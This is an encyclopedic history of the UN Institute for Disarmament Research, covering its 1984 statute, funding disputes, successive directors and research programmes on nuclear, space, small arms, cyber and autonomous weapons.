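# The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR): history and mandate, 1978 to 2026

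## From the French proposal to the statute, 1978 to 1985

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a small research institute in Geneva. It studies disarmament, meaning the reduction or abolition of weapons by agreement between states, and related questions of international security. UNIDIR is part of the United Nations and its staff are UN officials, but it has its own governing board and its own statute, or founding rules, which the General Assembly approved on 17 December 1984. It produces studies and data and brings diplomats and experts together to discuss them, but it does not negotiate treaties or inspect weapons. Governments fund most of this work through voluntary contributions.

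### Why states wanted an institute

The diplomats who read UNIDIR's studies work in several bodies. In the General Assembly, every UN member has one vote. Its First Committee handles disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions and sends them to the full Assembly. The Disarmament Commission, which also includes every member, only deliberates. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, called the Committee on Disarmament until February 1984, is the standing forum where states negotiate multilateral arms control treaties. The Department for Disarmament Affairs, part of the UN Secretariat, served these bodies in the early 1980s, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs does so today. The United States and the Soviet Union, which held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, negotiated over them bilaterally.

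Taking part in disarmament talks requires technical knowledge, such as whether a seismograph can tell a small nuclear test from an earthquake. In the 1970s the defence ministries and weapons laboratories of the large military powers held most of that knowledge. A state with three diplomats in Geneva and no nuclear programme often had to rely on figures from the governments whose arsenals were under negotiation.

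In 1978 the General Assembly held its first special session devoted to disarmament, and more than 140 states took part. They adopted by consensus a Final Document that gave the highest priority to nuclear disarmament and the prevention of nuclear war, and assigned primary responsibility for nuclear disarmament to the states with nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1984) reproduces a passage in which they also agreed that every state has a duty to contribute to disarmament efforts. A state can do little to fulfil that duty if it cannot judge the proposals before it. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France made this connection in his address of 25 May 1978, when he proposed an international institute for disarmament research. He argued that the whole international community should have equal access to expertise because disarmament "is not the monopoly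 of a few", a line UNIDIR still quoted in its fortieth-anniversary brochure in 2020.

Funding was harder to settle. Every UN member must pay yearly dues, which finance the regular budget that the Assembly controls. States and other donors may also make voluntary contributions. They can earmark these tightly for one project, earmark them softly for a programme, or leave them unearmarked for the recipient to spend as it decides. UNIDIR's subvention is a yearly grant from the regular budget. Dues are steadier than voluntary contributions, but using them means that every member helps pay for the institute, including members that would rather not.

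### An interim institute inside UNITAR

The Assembly moved slowly, as the chronology in UNIDIR (1996) shows. In resolution 33/71 K of 14 December 1978, it only asked the Secretary-General to report on "possible ways of establishing" and running such an institute, with advice from his Advisory Board on Disarmament Studies, whose members he appointed as individuals. He recommended an interim arrangement, which the Assembly welcomed in resolution 34/83 M of 11 December 1979. The institute would operate within UNITAR, the UN Institute for Training and Research, until the second special session on disarmament, due in 1982.

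UNITAR's board decided to found the institute on 8 April 1980, placing it in Geneva with its own scientific Advisory Council. Work began on 1 October 1980 under Liviu Bota of Romania and his deputy, Jacques Huntzinger of France. On 12 December the Assembly, in resolution 35/152 H, welcomed what UNITAR had done. The Advisory Council adopted a first research programme in May 1981, and the institute had two publications ready for delegates when the second special session met.

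At that session, on 25 June 1982, Norway proposed to take UNIDIR out of UNITAR and make it autonomous within the UN. The Assembly agreed on 13 December in resolution 37/99 K. UNIDIR was to function as an autonomous institution in close relationship with the Department for Disarmament Affairs. The Secretary-General's Advisory Board was to also serve as its Board of Trustees and draft a statute. Voluntary contributions from states and from public and private organizations were to fund the institute's activities, a provision that led to two years of argument.

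UNIDIR's anniversary brochure leaves out most of this history, stating that the Assembly established the institute in 1980 "as an autonomous institution within the United Nations". UNIDIR did start work that year, but UNITAR's board founded it under a temporary arrangement, and it became autonomous more than two years later. The summary in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Activities of the United Nations institute for disarmament research* (1991) describes these stages separately. In the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states traced UNIDIR back to their request of December 1979. Because UNIDIR began as a provisional institute within another UN body, it had no settled income or rules of its own. It had to obtain both from states that disagreed about its income.

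### Two years of drafting

The Board of Trustees wrote a draft statute in September 1983. The Board tried to keep the principle of voluntary funding while allowing the Assembly to pay some costs from the regular budget. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, the expert panel that examines UN spending for the Assembly, found the draft vague and warned of trouble later. On 20 December 1983 the Assembly returned the draft without acting on it and asked the Board to clarify the provisions.

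UNIDIR was by then in debt. According to the Secretary-General's report of November 1984, *Draft statute of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (UN General Assembly, 1984), the institute already had a deficit of $92,400 when its accounts left UNITAR on 1 January 1983. The deficit had reached $159,700 by the end of September 1984, and he expected it to be about $175,000 by the end of the year, compared with voluntary income of roughly $300,000 a year. He saw no prospect of covering the gap from donations and asked the Assembly for a one-time grant, or else an advance that UNIDIR would repay.

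The Board had adopted a budget of $439,200 for 1985. It counted on $293,000 from three firm, voluntary government pledges and recommended a subvention of $146,500. Four posts (a director, an assistant director and two general staff) would cost $249,600, more than half the total. The Secretary-General looked for savings in the Department for Disarmament Affairs to offset the subvention. He identified three low-priority items, including research papers and an internship scheme, but thought them too useful to cut. The subvention would therefore be new spending that members' dues would have to cover.

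### What the statute provides

The UN General Assembly annexed the final twelve-article text to resolution 39/148 H. Article I defines UNIDIR as "an autonomous institution within the framework of the United Nations" for independent research on disarmament and related problems, particularly international security. It also requires the institute to work closely with the Department for Disarmament Affairs.

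Article II contains the mandate. UNIDIR must work on the basis of the 1978 Final Document, which ties it to a text that nuclear and non-nuclear states alike had accepted, with nuclear disarmament at the top. Its work then has four aims:

- to give the international community "more diversified and complete data" on security, the arms race and disarmament in all fields, above all the nuclear field, so as to help negotiations towards greater security for all states and towards economic and social development;
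- to promote "informed participation by all States" in disarmament efforts;
- to assist negotiations already under way, and wider efforts for security at lower levels of armament, with "objective and factual studies and analyses";
- to carry out deeper, forward-looking and long-term research that gives a general insight into the problems and stimulates "new initiatives for new negotiations".

The second aim restates Giscard d'Estaing's argument. The third and fourth can conflict in practice, since a delegation in the middle of a negotiation wants a paper next month on the clause in dispute, while long-term research may concern weapons that nobody is negotiating about yet. The statute does not rank these two aims or list the weapons that UNIDIR may study. Nuclear arms come first, but the phrases "in all fields" and "forward-looking" left room for other subjects, and later directors used it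 to take up digital technology.

The article ends by requiring UNIDIR to take the Assembly's relevant recommendations into account and to be organized in a way that ensures participation "on an equitable political and geographical basis". In 1984 that would have meant a balance between East, West and the non-aligned countries as well as between continents. The draft budget for 1985 went some way toward meeting this requirement by allotting $33,000, its largest item for outside research, to fellowships for scholars from developing countries.

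Most of the remaining articles divide up powers.

| Matter | Who decides | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, work programme and annual budget | The Board, on the Director's proposals | III, IV, VIII |
| Choice of Director | The Secretary-General, after consulting the Board | IV |
| Choice of staff | The Director, signing in the Secretary-General's name | IV |
| Senior fellows, for up to a year at a time | The Director, with the Board's approval | V |
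| Unrestricted gifts, and gifts for an activity the Board has approved | The Director | VII |
| All other gifts | The Board, taking account of the Secretary-General's comments | VII |
| Custody of funds and annual accounts | The UN Controller, with the UN Board of Auditors as auditor | VII |
| Subvention | The Assembly, on the Board's recommendation | III, VIII |
| Changes to the statute | The Assembly | XII |

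Under this scheme, UNIDIR chooses its own subjects, hires its own researchers and raises its own money. The Secretary-General appoints the Director and, because the members of his Advisory Board serve as the trustees, nearly everyone who governs the institute. The Director sits on the Board ex officio. UN staff and financial rules apply throughout. The Secretary-General must provide administrative support, but article IX requires UNIDIR to reimburse the UN for it. The Controller sets the amount after consulting the Director.

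Article IV contains the firmest protection of UNIDIR's independence. Neither the Director nor the staff may "seek or receive instructions from any Government", or from any other authority outside the United Nations. This protects the institute from donors and host countries, but not from the UN itself, to which the staff remain responsible. The statute has no clause on who may approve or block a publication. The Assembly invited the Director to report to it every year, and under article IV the Board approves the reports before they go to the Assembly.

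Donors' influence is similarly limited. The Director may accept earmarked money only if the Board has approved the activity or agrees to the gift itself, so a government cannot add a subject to the programme simply by paying for it. It can still choose which approved subjects to fund, and this choice mattered because three pledges made up all of the Institute's assured income for 1985.

Article VII, on finance, makes voluntary contributions the principal source of income. A subvention may help with the costs of the Director and staff, and research is outside its scope. Its size depends on what the statute calls "assured income", the voluntary money that donors have already paid or pledged in writing when the UN considers the request. If *V* is that income for the year and *S* the subvention, then

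*S* ≤ ½ *V*

so the subvention can never exceed a third of the two together. The Board's request for 1985 stood exactly at the ceiling, half of $293,000. The formula has an awkward consequence. When donations fall, the permitted subvention falls with them, and UNIDIR can draw least on the regular budget in the years when it most needs to. Even the ceiling is no entitlement, because the Assembly may grant less or nothing.

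The regular budget, funded by members' dues, must cover the full cost of any specific activity that the Assembly asks UNIDIR to add to its programme. No other UNIDIR work is funded entirely this way. The first such request came at the meeting that approved the statute. Shortly before that vote, the Assembly adopted resolution 39/147 on Israeli nuclear armament by 94 votes to 2, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked UNIDIR to work with the Department for Disarmament Affairs on a report on the subject within a year, and to consult the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. The statute does not specify whether the Board could refuse such a request.

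### The vote of 17 December 1984

Nigeria had introduced the draft resolution in the First Committee on behalf of some twenty-five states, including France and Norway. When the committee voted on 3 December, every delegate who spoke objected to the use of member states' dues. The UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Sixth Meeting* (1984) gives their reasons.

The American delegate, Liebowitz, read out the funding clause of resolution 37/99 K and argued that mixed funding contradicted it. Liebowitz said that the budget committee had proposed in 1983 to resolve the vagueness by making the funding purely voluntary, and that the Board had chosen to ignore the resolution. The United States would join a consensus if the statute returned to purely voluntary funding. It objected to two or three provisions but not to the research.

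On this point the Soviet Union agreed with the United States. Its delegate, Batsanov, called dual financing "a very dangerous precedent" that could inflate the regular budget. He also warned that some large contributors might withhold the share of their dues meant for UNIDIR, and that the institute's authority would suffer. Britain's delegate, Godson, thought $293,000 was enough for everything UNIDIR needed to do, and wanted any money from the regular budget to go only to the Director and two administrative staff. Japan feared unchecked growth in the UN's financial burdens, and West Germany complained of financial ambiguities.

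The American reading of resolution 37/99 K is the natural one. Supporters of the statute could have replied that the clause covered the institute's "activities", whereas the subvention would pay for salaries, but nobody made that argument in the committee, and the supporters had enough votes without it.

A separate vote on the paragraph approving the statute let critics oppose the funding without opposing the institute. At the Soviet Union's request, the committee voted on that paragraph first and then on the resolution as a whole, and the full Assembly did the same on 17 December. According to the UN General Assembly's *102nd Plenary Meeting* (1984), the paragraph passed by 114 votes to 3, with 20 abstentions. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The Soviet Union and most of its allies abstained, but so did West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, so objections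 to the funding crossed the usual Cold War division. Nearly all the states that had opposed the paragraph or abstained on it then supported the whole resolution, which passed by 141 votes to 1, with only the United States against. Haiti, Israel and Japan abstained, the first two without giving a reason in either meeting. Cuba, which had voted in favour, asked the Assembly to record that partial funding from the regular budget set no precedent for other institutes that rely on voluntary contributions.

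The statute took effect on 1 January 1985. Bota, who had run the institute since its first day inside UNITAR, stayed on as Director.

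## The first directors and a wider agenda, 1980 to 2008

### Bota's small institute

In 1980, Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim appointed Liviu Bota, a senior official at the UN's disarmament centre, to run UNIDIR. Bota had not applied for the job and, as he recalled in UNIDIR's *Reflections* (2020), did not have the formal backing of the Romanian government. The institute never had more than ten people while he ran it.

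Bota began by asking what a UN institute could add to the existing research centres, so the first project was a survey of the field. It became the *Repertory of Disarmament Research*, a guide to research centres, journals, books and the main UN documents. The institute's first publication, by Bota's account, was *Risks of Unintentional Nuclear War* (1982) by Daniel Frei, with Christian Catrina. It examines how a nuclear war could start by mistake, for example if a government misreads the other side in a crisis. Bota later called the choice of topic "an act of courage", because Europe was then arguing over new medium-range missiles and many people expected a nuclear war. The topic also suited an institute that answered to both blocs, since neither wanted a war by mistake. Frei followed it with *Perceived Images* (1986), a study of how American and Soviet negotiators saw each other. In an accompanying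 statement, Bota accepted that states face real threats and wanted to separate these from threats that rest mostly on assumptions.

In 1986 the Board of Trustees made outer space the "primary task of UNIDIR". Three years earlier the United States had announced research into missile defences, including weapons in orbit, and the Conference on Disarmament was discussing how to prevent an arms race in space. According to UNIDIR, an early study by Vladlen Vereshchetin of the Soviet Union, with advice from a steering group of eight nations, set out the general principles of international law that limit military uses of space and suggested a legal regime to protect satellites. A longer volume, UNIDIR's *Disarmament* (1987), dealt with space more broadly. Under later directors the work moved from law towards monitoring. A 1995 book proposed an international network of ground stations to track objects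 in orbit, which its backers hoped would make activity in space more transparent and predictable.

### Romania detains the Director

By the time the Board gave space this priority, Bota was no longer in Geneva. In late December 1985 the Romanian ambassador telephoned to invite him to Bucharest for a day or two of consultations on a disarmament initiative by the president, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Bota went, realized that someone was following him, and then learned that he could not leave the country. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN diplomat missing for six months*, published in June 1986, independently supports the main points of his account. It reports that he left Geneva on Christmas Day, whereas he dates the start of his detention to 27 December.

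Romania told the UN that Bota had resigned. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar refused to accept the resignation because UN staff rules require officials to submit their resignations personally. He appealed to Ceaușescu twice, and the United States and several West European and African governments also took up the case. Friends who reached Bota by telephone said he wanted to return. When his wife was in intensive care in Geneva that spring, the UN asked Romania to let him visit her and got no response.

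Bota recalls that the First Committee devoted a whole meeting to his case in 1987, but the United Nations index of speeches (1986) dates the committee's discussion to 6 November 1986. Another entry in the index shows that the Assembly's budget and staff committee took up the case eleven days later under the topic of UN officials' immunities. According to a biography, FUMN's *Ambasador Liviu Aurelian Bota*, he could not resume his UN duties until February 1988. Bota says that a Romanian delegate admitted ten years later that his detention was political.

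Bota's contract as Director expired on 31 December 1986, according to the Board's report in the United Nations' *Review and Implementation of the Concluding Document of the Twelfth Special Session* (1987). The Secretary-General gave him a new contract at the same rank, but not as Director, and the directorship stood vacant for six months. This is why some sources end his term in 1986 and others, including UNIDIR's own list of directors, in 1987.

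The statute forbids UNIDIR's staff to take instructions from any government, but Romania had no need to instruct the Director when it could keep him from working. The UN rejected Bota's false resignation and kept him employed. The Monitor reported signs that another Romanian official wanted the job, and a habit among East European officials of passing certain posts along, but the UN chose the next Director from Sri Lanka. The institute still went eighteen months without a working Director. Bota was the most senior UN official ever to disappear in this way, though 41 other staff members had gone missing or been detained or imprisoned over the previous ten years. Romania later did much the same to Dumitru Mazilu, a UN special rapporteur, and the US government argued before the International Court of Justice that he had a right to travel to Geneva.

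### Dhanapala and the end of the Cold War

Jayantha Dhanapala, a career diplomat and former Sri Lankan ambassador in Geneva, became Director on 1 July 1987. The institute was short of money. In 1986, with the UN in financial crisis, the Board had recommended a subvention of $98,500 instead of the $162,200 it first planned, and it now wanted the new Director to raise funds energetically.

For 1988, six governments had given or pledged $339,500 in convertible currency, including $210,000 from France. The Soviet Union, which had objected to the institute's mixed funding in 1984, gave 200,000 roubles, worth $315,500 on paper but not convertible into other currencies. The Board therefore left the roubles out when it applied the statute's formula, and asked for a subvention of $169,700, half of the convertible income. It assigned roughly nine-tenths of the roubles to travel and expert meetings.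 Roubles could pay for events like the conference UNIDIR held with a Soviet institute at Sochi in March 1988, which followed a similar one at Baku in June 1987.

The statute required political balance, and this shaped the research too. On conventional forces in Europe, the Board commissioned one report from a French institute and another from an East German one, then brought experts together to discuss both. The research also included a Soviet study of verification (how states check that others are keeping an agreement) and a series in which authors from New Zealand, Argentina and Sri Lanka explained their countries' ideas of security. Dhanapala also started a quarterly newsletter in English and French and a series of short research papers. Regional conferences of research institutes in Algiers, São Paulo and Beijing served the aim of informed participation more directly than another book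 from Geneva would have.

Because UNIDIR published so many authors from rival states, it needed a rule about whose views its publications expressed. In the preface to *Disarmament Research*, the Sochi proceedings, Dhanapala wrote that the institute takes no position on what participants say but takes responsibility for deciding that the work merits publication. The United Nations report on UNIDIR's activities in 1988 applies the same rule to commissioned studies. The rule filled a gap in the statute, which does not mention publication decisions. It also meant that a UNIDIR report was not a UN position, so a government that disliked one could blame its author.

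The Assembly marked the institute's tenth anniversary with resolution 45/62 G of December 1990. (The Director's report of 1996 gives the date as 4 December, and UNIDIR's chronology gives it as 14 December.) The Assembly encouraged independent research on the foreseeable consequences of disarmament and asked UNIDIR to report on its economic aspects with help from independent experts. At the time, governments were beginning to cut forces and arms factories were losing orders. Keith Hartley's study for UNIDIR treated disarmament as an investment, with costs that come before the benefits. It was published in 1993, after Dhanapala's term had ended in June 1992.

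### Civil wars and small arms under Lodgaard

Sverre Lodgaard arrived in November 1992 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which he had directed. During the Cold War, disarmament research had mostly concerned the arsenals of states. UNIDIR (1996) argued that this work should continue, but more effort should go into eliminating "arms that actually kill", which in the 1990s were mainly rifles and other light weapons used in civil wars.

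The largest project of these years, Disarmament and Conflict Resolution, began in the autumn of 1994 under Virginia Gamba. It examined what happens when peacekeepers try to disarm the parties to a civil war. The staff first sent 30 countries a long questionnaire for soldiers and civilians who had done this work. Military officers on loan from their governments helped interpret the answers. Junior researchers, each with an outside mentor, then wrote case studies of eleven operations: the 1979 Commonwealth operation in Rhodesia and those in the former Yugoslavia, Somalia, Angola, Cambodia, El Salvador, Central America, Namibia, Mozambique, Liberia and Haiti. Workshops and policy papers followed.

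According to the Director's report in the United Nations' *Review of the Implementation of the Recommendations and Decisions* (1996), the questionnaires gave no basis for statistical conclusions, though most contained insights from the field. The Board thought a general summary of lessons would be misguided because no two cases were alike. It preferred a catalogue of techniques that planners of a new operation could choose from, with the conditions under which each had worked or failed.

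The project led UNIDIR into small arms control in West Africa. In March 1996 Lodgaard attended a ceremony in Timbuktu where Mali burned 2,654 weapons to mark the end of the war in its north. UNIDIR then planned a workshop for diplomats, customs officers and police from eight countries in the region on how to curb the flow of arms across their borders. Because it was autonomous, UNIDIR could invite non-governmental organizations as well as governments. Canada, the Netherlands and Norway supported the work. Funding may partly explain the new direction, as the Board noted that arms control budgets had shrunk since the Cold War while UNIDIR was receiving more from funds for disarmament and development.

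UNIDIR continued to work on nuclear weapons and regional security. In 1996 it published a study by Jan Prawitz and James Leonard of a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also ran a group of some 25 experts, mostly from the region, who could meet while official talks were stuck on differences between Israel and Egypt. Leonard was both a member of the Board of Trustees and one of the project's two main consultants. Another trustee, John Simpson, directed the British centre that was preparing a book with UNIDIR on the 1995 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such overlaps were hard to avoid in a field as small as disarmament research, but they meant that some of the people who approved the programme also helped to carry it out. According to the United Nations report on its 1996 session, the Board spent one day reviewing the institute.

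In its anniversary brochure, UNIDIR states that it supported delegates as they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The claim has some basis for chemical weapons, since UNIDIR published a guide to the talks in 1990, while they were still going on. Lodgaard was much more restrained about nuclear tests in his own report. Once an issue reaches the negotiating table in the Conference on Disarmament, he wrote, "there is usually no further role for UNIDIR research", because the delegations explore the options themselves in great detail. UNIDIR's latest study on the test ban concerned satellite monitoring, which was not among the methods the negotiators were adopting. Lodgaard saw the institute as more useful before talks began, when it could sort out the questions, and in explaining the issues to a wider public. His account is more believable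 than the brochure's because, as Director, he had every reason to advertise the institute's work.

### Ten staff and $1.7 million

In 1996 UNIDIR's staff list still had only ten people, including a language editor, an administrative assistant and two secretaries. Most of the research came from people on short project contracts, consultants in cities such as Stockholm and Washington, and visiting fellows who stayed for three to six months. This let the institute take up a new subject quickly and drop it when the money ran out, but it also made expertise hard to keep. Lodgaard's Middle East project was funded for two years, and the Board extended it to avoid wasting contacts that had only just formed. In 1996 the Board concluded that the core staff was too small.

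UNIDIR gave its 1995 budget as approximately $1.7 million. This seems to be the money available, which the Board put at $1,730,600, rather than spending, which it estimated at $1,484,000. Voluntary contributions provided $886,500 and the subvention $220,000, and much of the rest was carried over from the year before. The list of donors included 22 states, among them Myanmar, Sri Lanka and the United States, which had cast the only vote against the 1984 resolution. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Ploughshares Fund, the Winston Foundation and the United States Institute of Peace also gave grants.

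By June 1996 UNIDIR had pledges of $1.02 million for that year. Four of its many donors accounted for 83 per cent of the total: France ($279,700), Norway (about $252,700), the Netherlands ($163,200) and Switzerland ($152,900). Germany and Sweden had pledged $5,000 each, and NATO had pledged $15,400.

Most grants were earmarked for specific projects, so the subvention was one of the few sums that could pay for permanent staff. It had stayed at $220,000 a year in the 1990s, with no adjustment for inflation, although half of the voluntary income in 1995 would have been about $443,000. In 1996 the UN cut it to $198,000. The dollar had meanwhile lost about a quarter of its value against the Swiss franc, a serious problem for UNIDIR, which was based in Geneva and received nearly all its income in dollars. Lodgaard argued that the subvention was vital to UNIDIR's autonomy because governments would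 otherwise control all its money through their choice of projects. His argument was fair, but $198,000 could not have protected much of that autonomy. He resigned that autumn to run an institute in Oslo.

### Lewis and humanitarian disarmament

Patricia Lewis, a British nuclear physicist, was Director from 1997 to 2008, longer than anyone before her. She had run VERTIC, a London research group that specializes in verification. During her tenure, UNIDIR replaced its newsletter with a quarterly journal, *Disarmament Forum*. Kerstin Vignard edited the journal, which published articles by scholars, diplomats and people who worked on disarmament in the field. UNIDIR also began an annual conference on space security and invited industry as well as governments.

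The Conference on Disarmament negotiated no new treaty during these years. It works by consensus, so one state can block it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines had shown that willing governments, aid organizations and campaigners could negotiate outside the Conference without waiting for the large military powers. UNIDIR says it commented on early drafts of that treaty. In 1995 it had published a double issue of its newsletter on landmines, with Dutch support, in time for two international meetings on the subject.

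In 2004 UNIDIR started a project called Disarmament as Humanitarian Action to study what made disarmament negotiations succeed. The project started from the harm weapons do to people, whereas arms control usually starts from the military balance between states. Its research explored how diplomats might negotiate differently if they treated that harm as the problem to solve. The project included workshops for diplomats and produced four volumes of research.

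In May 2008, more than 100 states adopted a convention against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode on impact and kill civilians long afterwards. John Borrie, who led the UNIDIR project, later said that its research "fed directly into" the effort. The timing is consistent with this, and diplomats who had attended the workshops could have used what they heard. But this is the institute's own account of its influence, and Norway, which led the negotiations, had many other sources of advice and the support of a large campaign. It is reasonable to credit UNIDIR with helping to prepare for the negotiations, but there is no good evidence that the treaty would have been different without it.

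UNIDIR devoted an issue of its newsletter to information technology and international security in 1995, under Lodgaard. In 1998 Russia raised the subject in the First Committee, and the Assembly, in resolution 53/70, asked states for their views on threats to information systems. In August 1999 UNIDIR and the Department for Disarmament Affairs, which Dhanapala by then headed, held a meeting of experts on the subject in Geneva. The Assembly welcomed the meeting in resolution 54/49 a few months later. A first group of governmental experts met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report.

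In UNIDIR's anniversary brochure, Latha Reddy, co-chair of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, says the institute "helped pioneer" this discussion. The commission worked with UNIDIR, so the praise is not quite independent, but the Assembly's resolution supports a limited version of the claim. Russia put the question to the UN, and UNIDIR gave experts an early place to discuss it. UNIDIR's annual Cyber Stability Conference did not begin until 2012.

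## Cyber, autonomous weapons and a funding review, 2009 to 2020

Theresa Hitchens of the United States became Director in 2009. The institute's agenda had widened since the 1990s, but it still had little money for permanent staff. In 2005 the General Assembly had recommended that the regular budget cover the core staff, but "within existing resources", meaning that states would add no money. In her 2010 Director's report, reposted by friedensnews.at (2010), Hitchens called the subvention the guarantee of UNIDIR's independence and said it had fallen far short of core staff costs.

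Hitchens reformed the institute and grouped its work into five areas, including "emerging threats". This gave new technology a standing place in the programme. In the late 1990s, the institute's work on information security had consisted of a meeting and a few publications.

### Cyber operations

In 2012 UNIDIR held the first of its yearly Cyber Stability Conferences, at which officials, companies and researchers discuss how to reduce the risk of conflict in computer networks. It published a reference work, *The Cyber Index*, in 2013. Jarmo Sareva, a Finnish diplomat who had been chairman and secretary of the First Committee, succeeded Hitchens in 2014 and continued this work.

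Much of it served the UN's groups of governmental experts, small panels that the Assembly sets up to study a subject and, if all members agree, report on it. Groups on information technology and security agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Before the next group met in August 2016, UNIDIR and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, held three closed workshops. According to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2017), the workshops covered norms of state behaviour, international law and the spread of malicious software tools, and helped show where participants agreed and disagreed. The UN then chose UNIDIR as the group's expert consultant, a role it had held before.

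The group ended its work in June 2017 without consensus. UNIDIR could brief the experts and draft papers for them, but it could not settle a political dispute between their governments. It devoted that year's Cyber Stability Conference, held in New York for the first time, to what states might do next.

### Increasingly autonomous weapons

UNIDIR began to study autonomous weapons, which can carry out some functions, such as finding or attacking a target, without a person directing each step, in 2013. In 2014 states took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. At the same time, UNIDIR started a series of primers for diplomats on what it called "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies". This wording made autonomy a matter of degree, which was useful while governments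 still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was.

The second phase of the project brought in scientists, companies and others who seldom attended arms control meetings. A meeting in April 2016 dealt with safety and unintentional risk, and UNIDIR published a paper on how autonomous weapons might cause accidents. No government wants an accident, which gave the subject the same diplomatic advantage as Frei's study of accidental nuclear war.

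In 2017 UNIDIR turned to what the diplomats would need next, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2018). A primer compared definitions, and a separate report examined how an adversary might hack an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR also designed an exercise in which officials worked through scenarios and considered how small technical changes could affect whether a system was lawful, acceptable or useful. In 2018 it turned to artificial intelligence, with primers on topics such as algorithmic bias (systematic error that a system picks up from its data or design) and an opponent's attacks on machine learning systems. Related work examined what human control could mean when many drones act together as a swarm.

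Diplomats used this expertise. UNIDIR's staff spoke at the treaty's 2016 review conference at the Chair's request, and in 2017 they briefed the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. This is evidence that UNIDIR had access to the discussions, but its influence on them is harder to show. States later agreed on guiding principles for their discussions of these weapons. In its anniversary brochure, UNIDIR lists the principles as a sign of progress but does not claim credit for them.

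### Sareva and the cost of four posts

While its research expanded, UNIDIR struggled to pay for its own administration. The regular budget provided $577,800 for 2014 and 2015 together, which, according to UNIDIR (2015), no longer covered the standard cost of the Director's post. Donors would pay for projects but were reluctant to pay for the staff who drew up contracts, kept accounts and reported on the work under UN rules. Some also paid late. In 2015 Sareva set up a Stability Fund from which a project could borrow until a donor's money arrived.

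That December the Assembly adopted resolution 70/69 to mark the institute's thirty-fifth anniversary. It called for a one-time increase in the subvention for 2018 and 2019 and for an independent review of how to fund and run UNIDIR afterwards. In *Statement during Thematic Discussion on Disarmament Machinery*, Sareva (2017) described the two requests as a package and a "delicate compromise" reached after long informal talks.

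The UN's Department of Management first determined that the institute needed four permanent staff: the Director, a chief of operations, a finance officer and an administrative assistant. The Secretary-General then asked for an extra $1,524,700 over two years, including $300,000 for the independent review. Without the review money, the request came to about $612,000 a year. Adding the ordinary subvention would have brought this to roughly $900,000 a year, close to the $938,000 that posts at those four grades cost in UNIDIR's 2018 budget.

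The statute would have allowed this. It caps the subvention at half of assured voluntary income, and in 2017 half of all voluntary contributions was about $1.38 million. The limit, which had caused much argument in 1984, was no longer the obstacle because states were granting far less than it permitted.

The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions endorsed the increase twice. The decision then passed to the Fifth Committee, where member states settle the UN budget. Sareva worried that its members would conclude from the accounts that UNIDIR was rich. The accounts for 2016 showed a surplus of $1.1 million, but UNIDIR had already committed 81 per cent of it to work in 2017. Sareva called the surplus "illusory" and warned that refusing the increase would break the compromise of 2015.

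The independent review took place in early 2018, but UNIDIR evidently did not get the larger subvention. It received $271,900 from the regular budget that year, less than in 2017.

| Year | Income | Spending | Core staff costs | Subvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.97 million | $2.07 million | $996,000 | about $289,000 (half the two-year grant) |
| 2016 | $3.28 million | $2.18 million | $1,080,000 | $252,500 (including $27,800 paid early) |
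| 2017 | $3.18 million | $2.31 million | $1,011,000 | $297,500 |
| 2018 | $7.51 million | $3.14 million | $1,229,000 | $271,900 |

In these four years the subvention covered between a fifth and a third of core staff costs. Income jumped in 2018 partly because UN rules count a multi-year pledge in full in the year the donor signs it. Norway had pledged $3.16 million and the Netherlands $1.2 million for 2019 to 2021. Without those two pledges, income would have been about $3.15 million, almost the same as the year before.

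### Dwan, the disarmament agenda and a technology programme

Renata Dwan of Ireland became Director in 2018. The institute had a sound reputation and more requests for advice than it could meet, but at the end of 2017 it had only five staff. Researchers worked on consultant contracts, under which they could not supervise anyone or use the UN's administrative software.

On 24 May 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres published a disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, with 40 actions for the UN system. UNIDIR was to take forward 10 of them and had a part in another 16. Its tasks included work on nuclear risks, arms in outer space, armed drones and long-range conventional weapons. Under the two actions that directly concerned new technology, UNIDIR was to produce accessible studies of new weapons technologies and bring governments together with companies and researchers to discuss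 them.

The agenda raised UNIDIR's standing, but the institute still had to find donors for the work. The agenda also brought the institute closer to the Secretary-General, and the statute does little to protect it from his influence. The Board of Trustees still had a role, and in June 2018 it approved a three-year research agenda that reflected Guterres's priorities.

The Secretary-General's response to the independent review came out on 31 July 2018, as a report that United Nations (2018) lists under the title *Thirty-fifth anniversary of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*. It was the first report by a Secretary-General on UNIDIR in more than 15 years. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2019) summarizes its proposals. Guterres wanted donors to make pledges for several years and to leave them unearmarked or tie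 them only to a programme. He also recommended a larger subvention to cover four things:

- the Director's salary and related costs;
- at least one more professional post, for an officer who could certify spending and stand in for the Director;
- regular briefings for member states and groups of states;
- three events a year in countries outside the OECD, the organization of mostly wealthy economies.

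This staffing request was for two guaranteed posts, down from four in 2016. The other two items are activities, but the statute reserves the subvention for the Director and staff. Those activities are easier to justify under a separate provision of the statute, under which the regular budget pays for specific work the Assembly requests. The briefings and events also gave states without large foreign ministries a reason to vote for the money.

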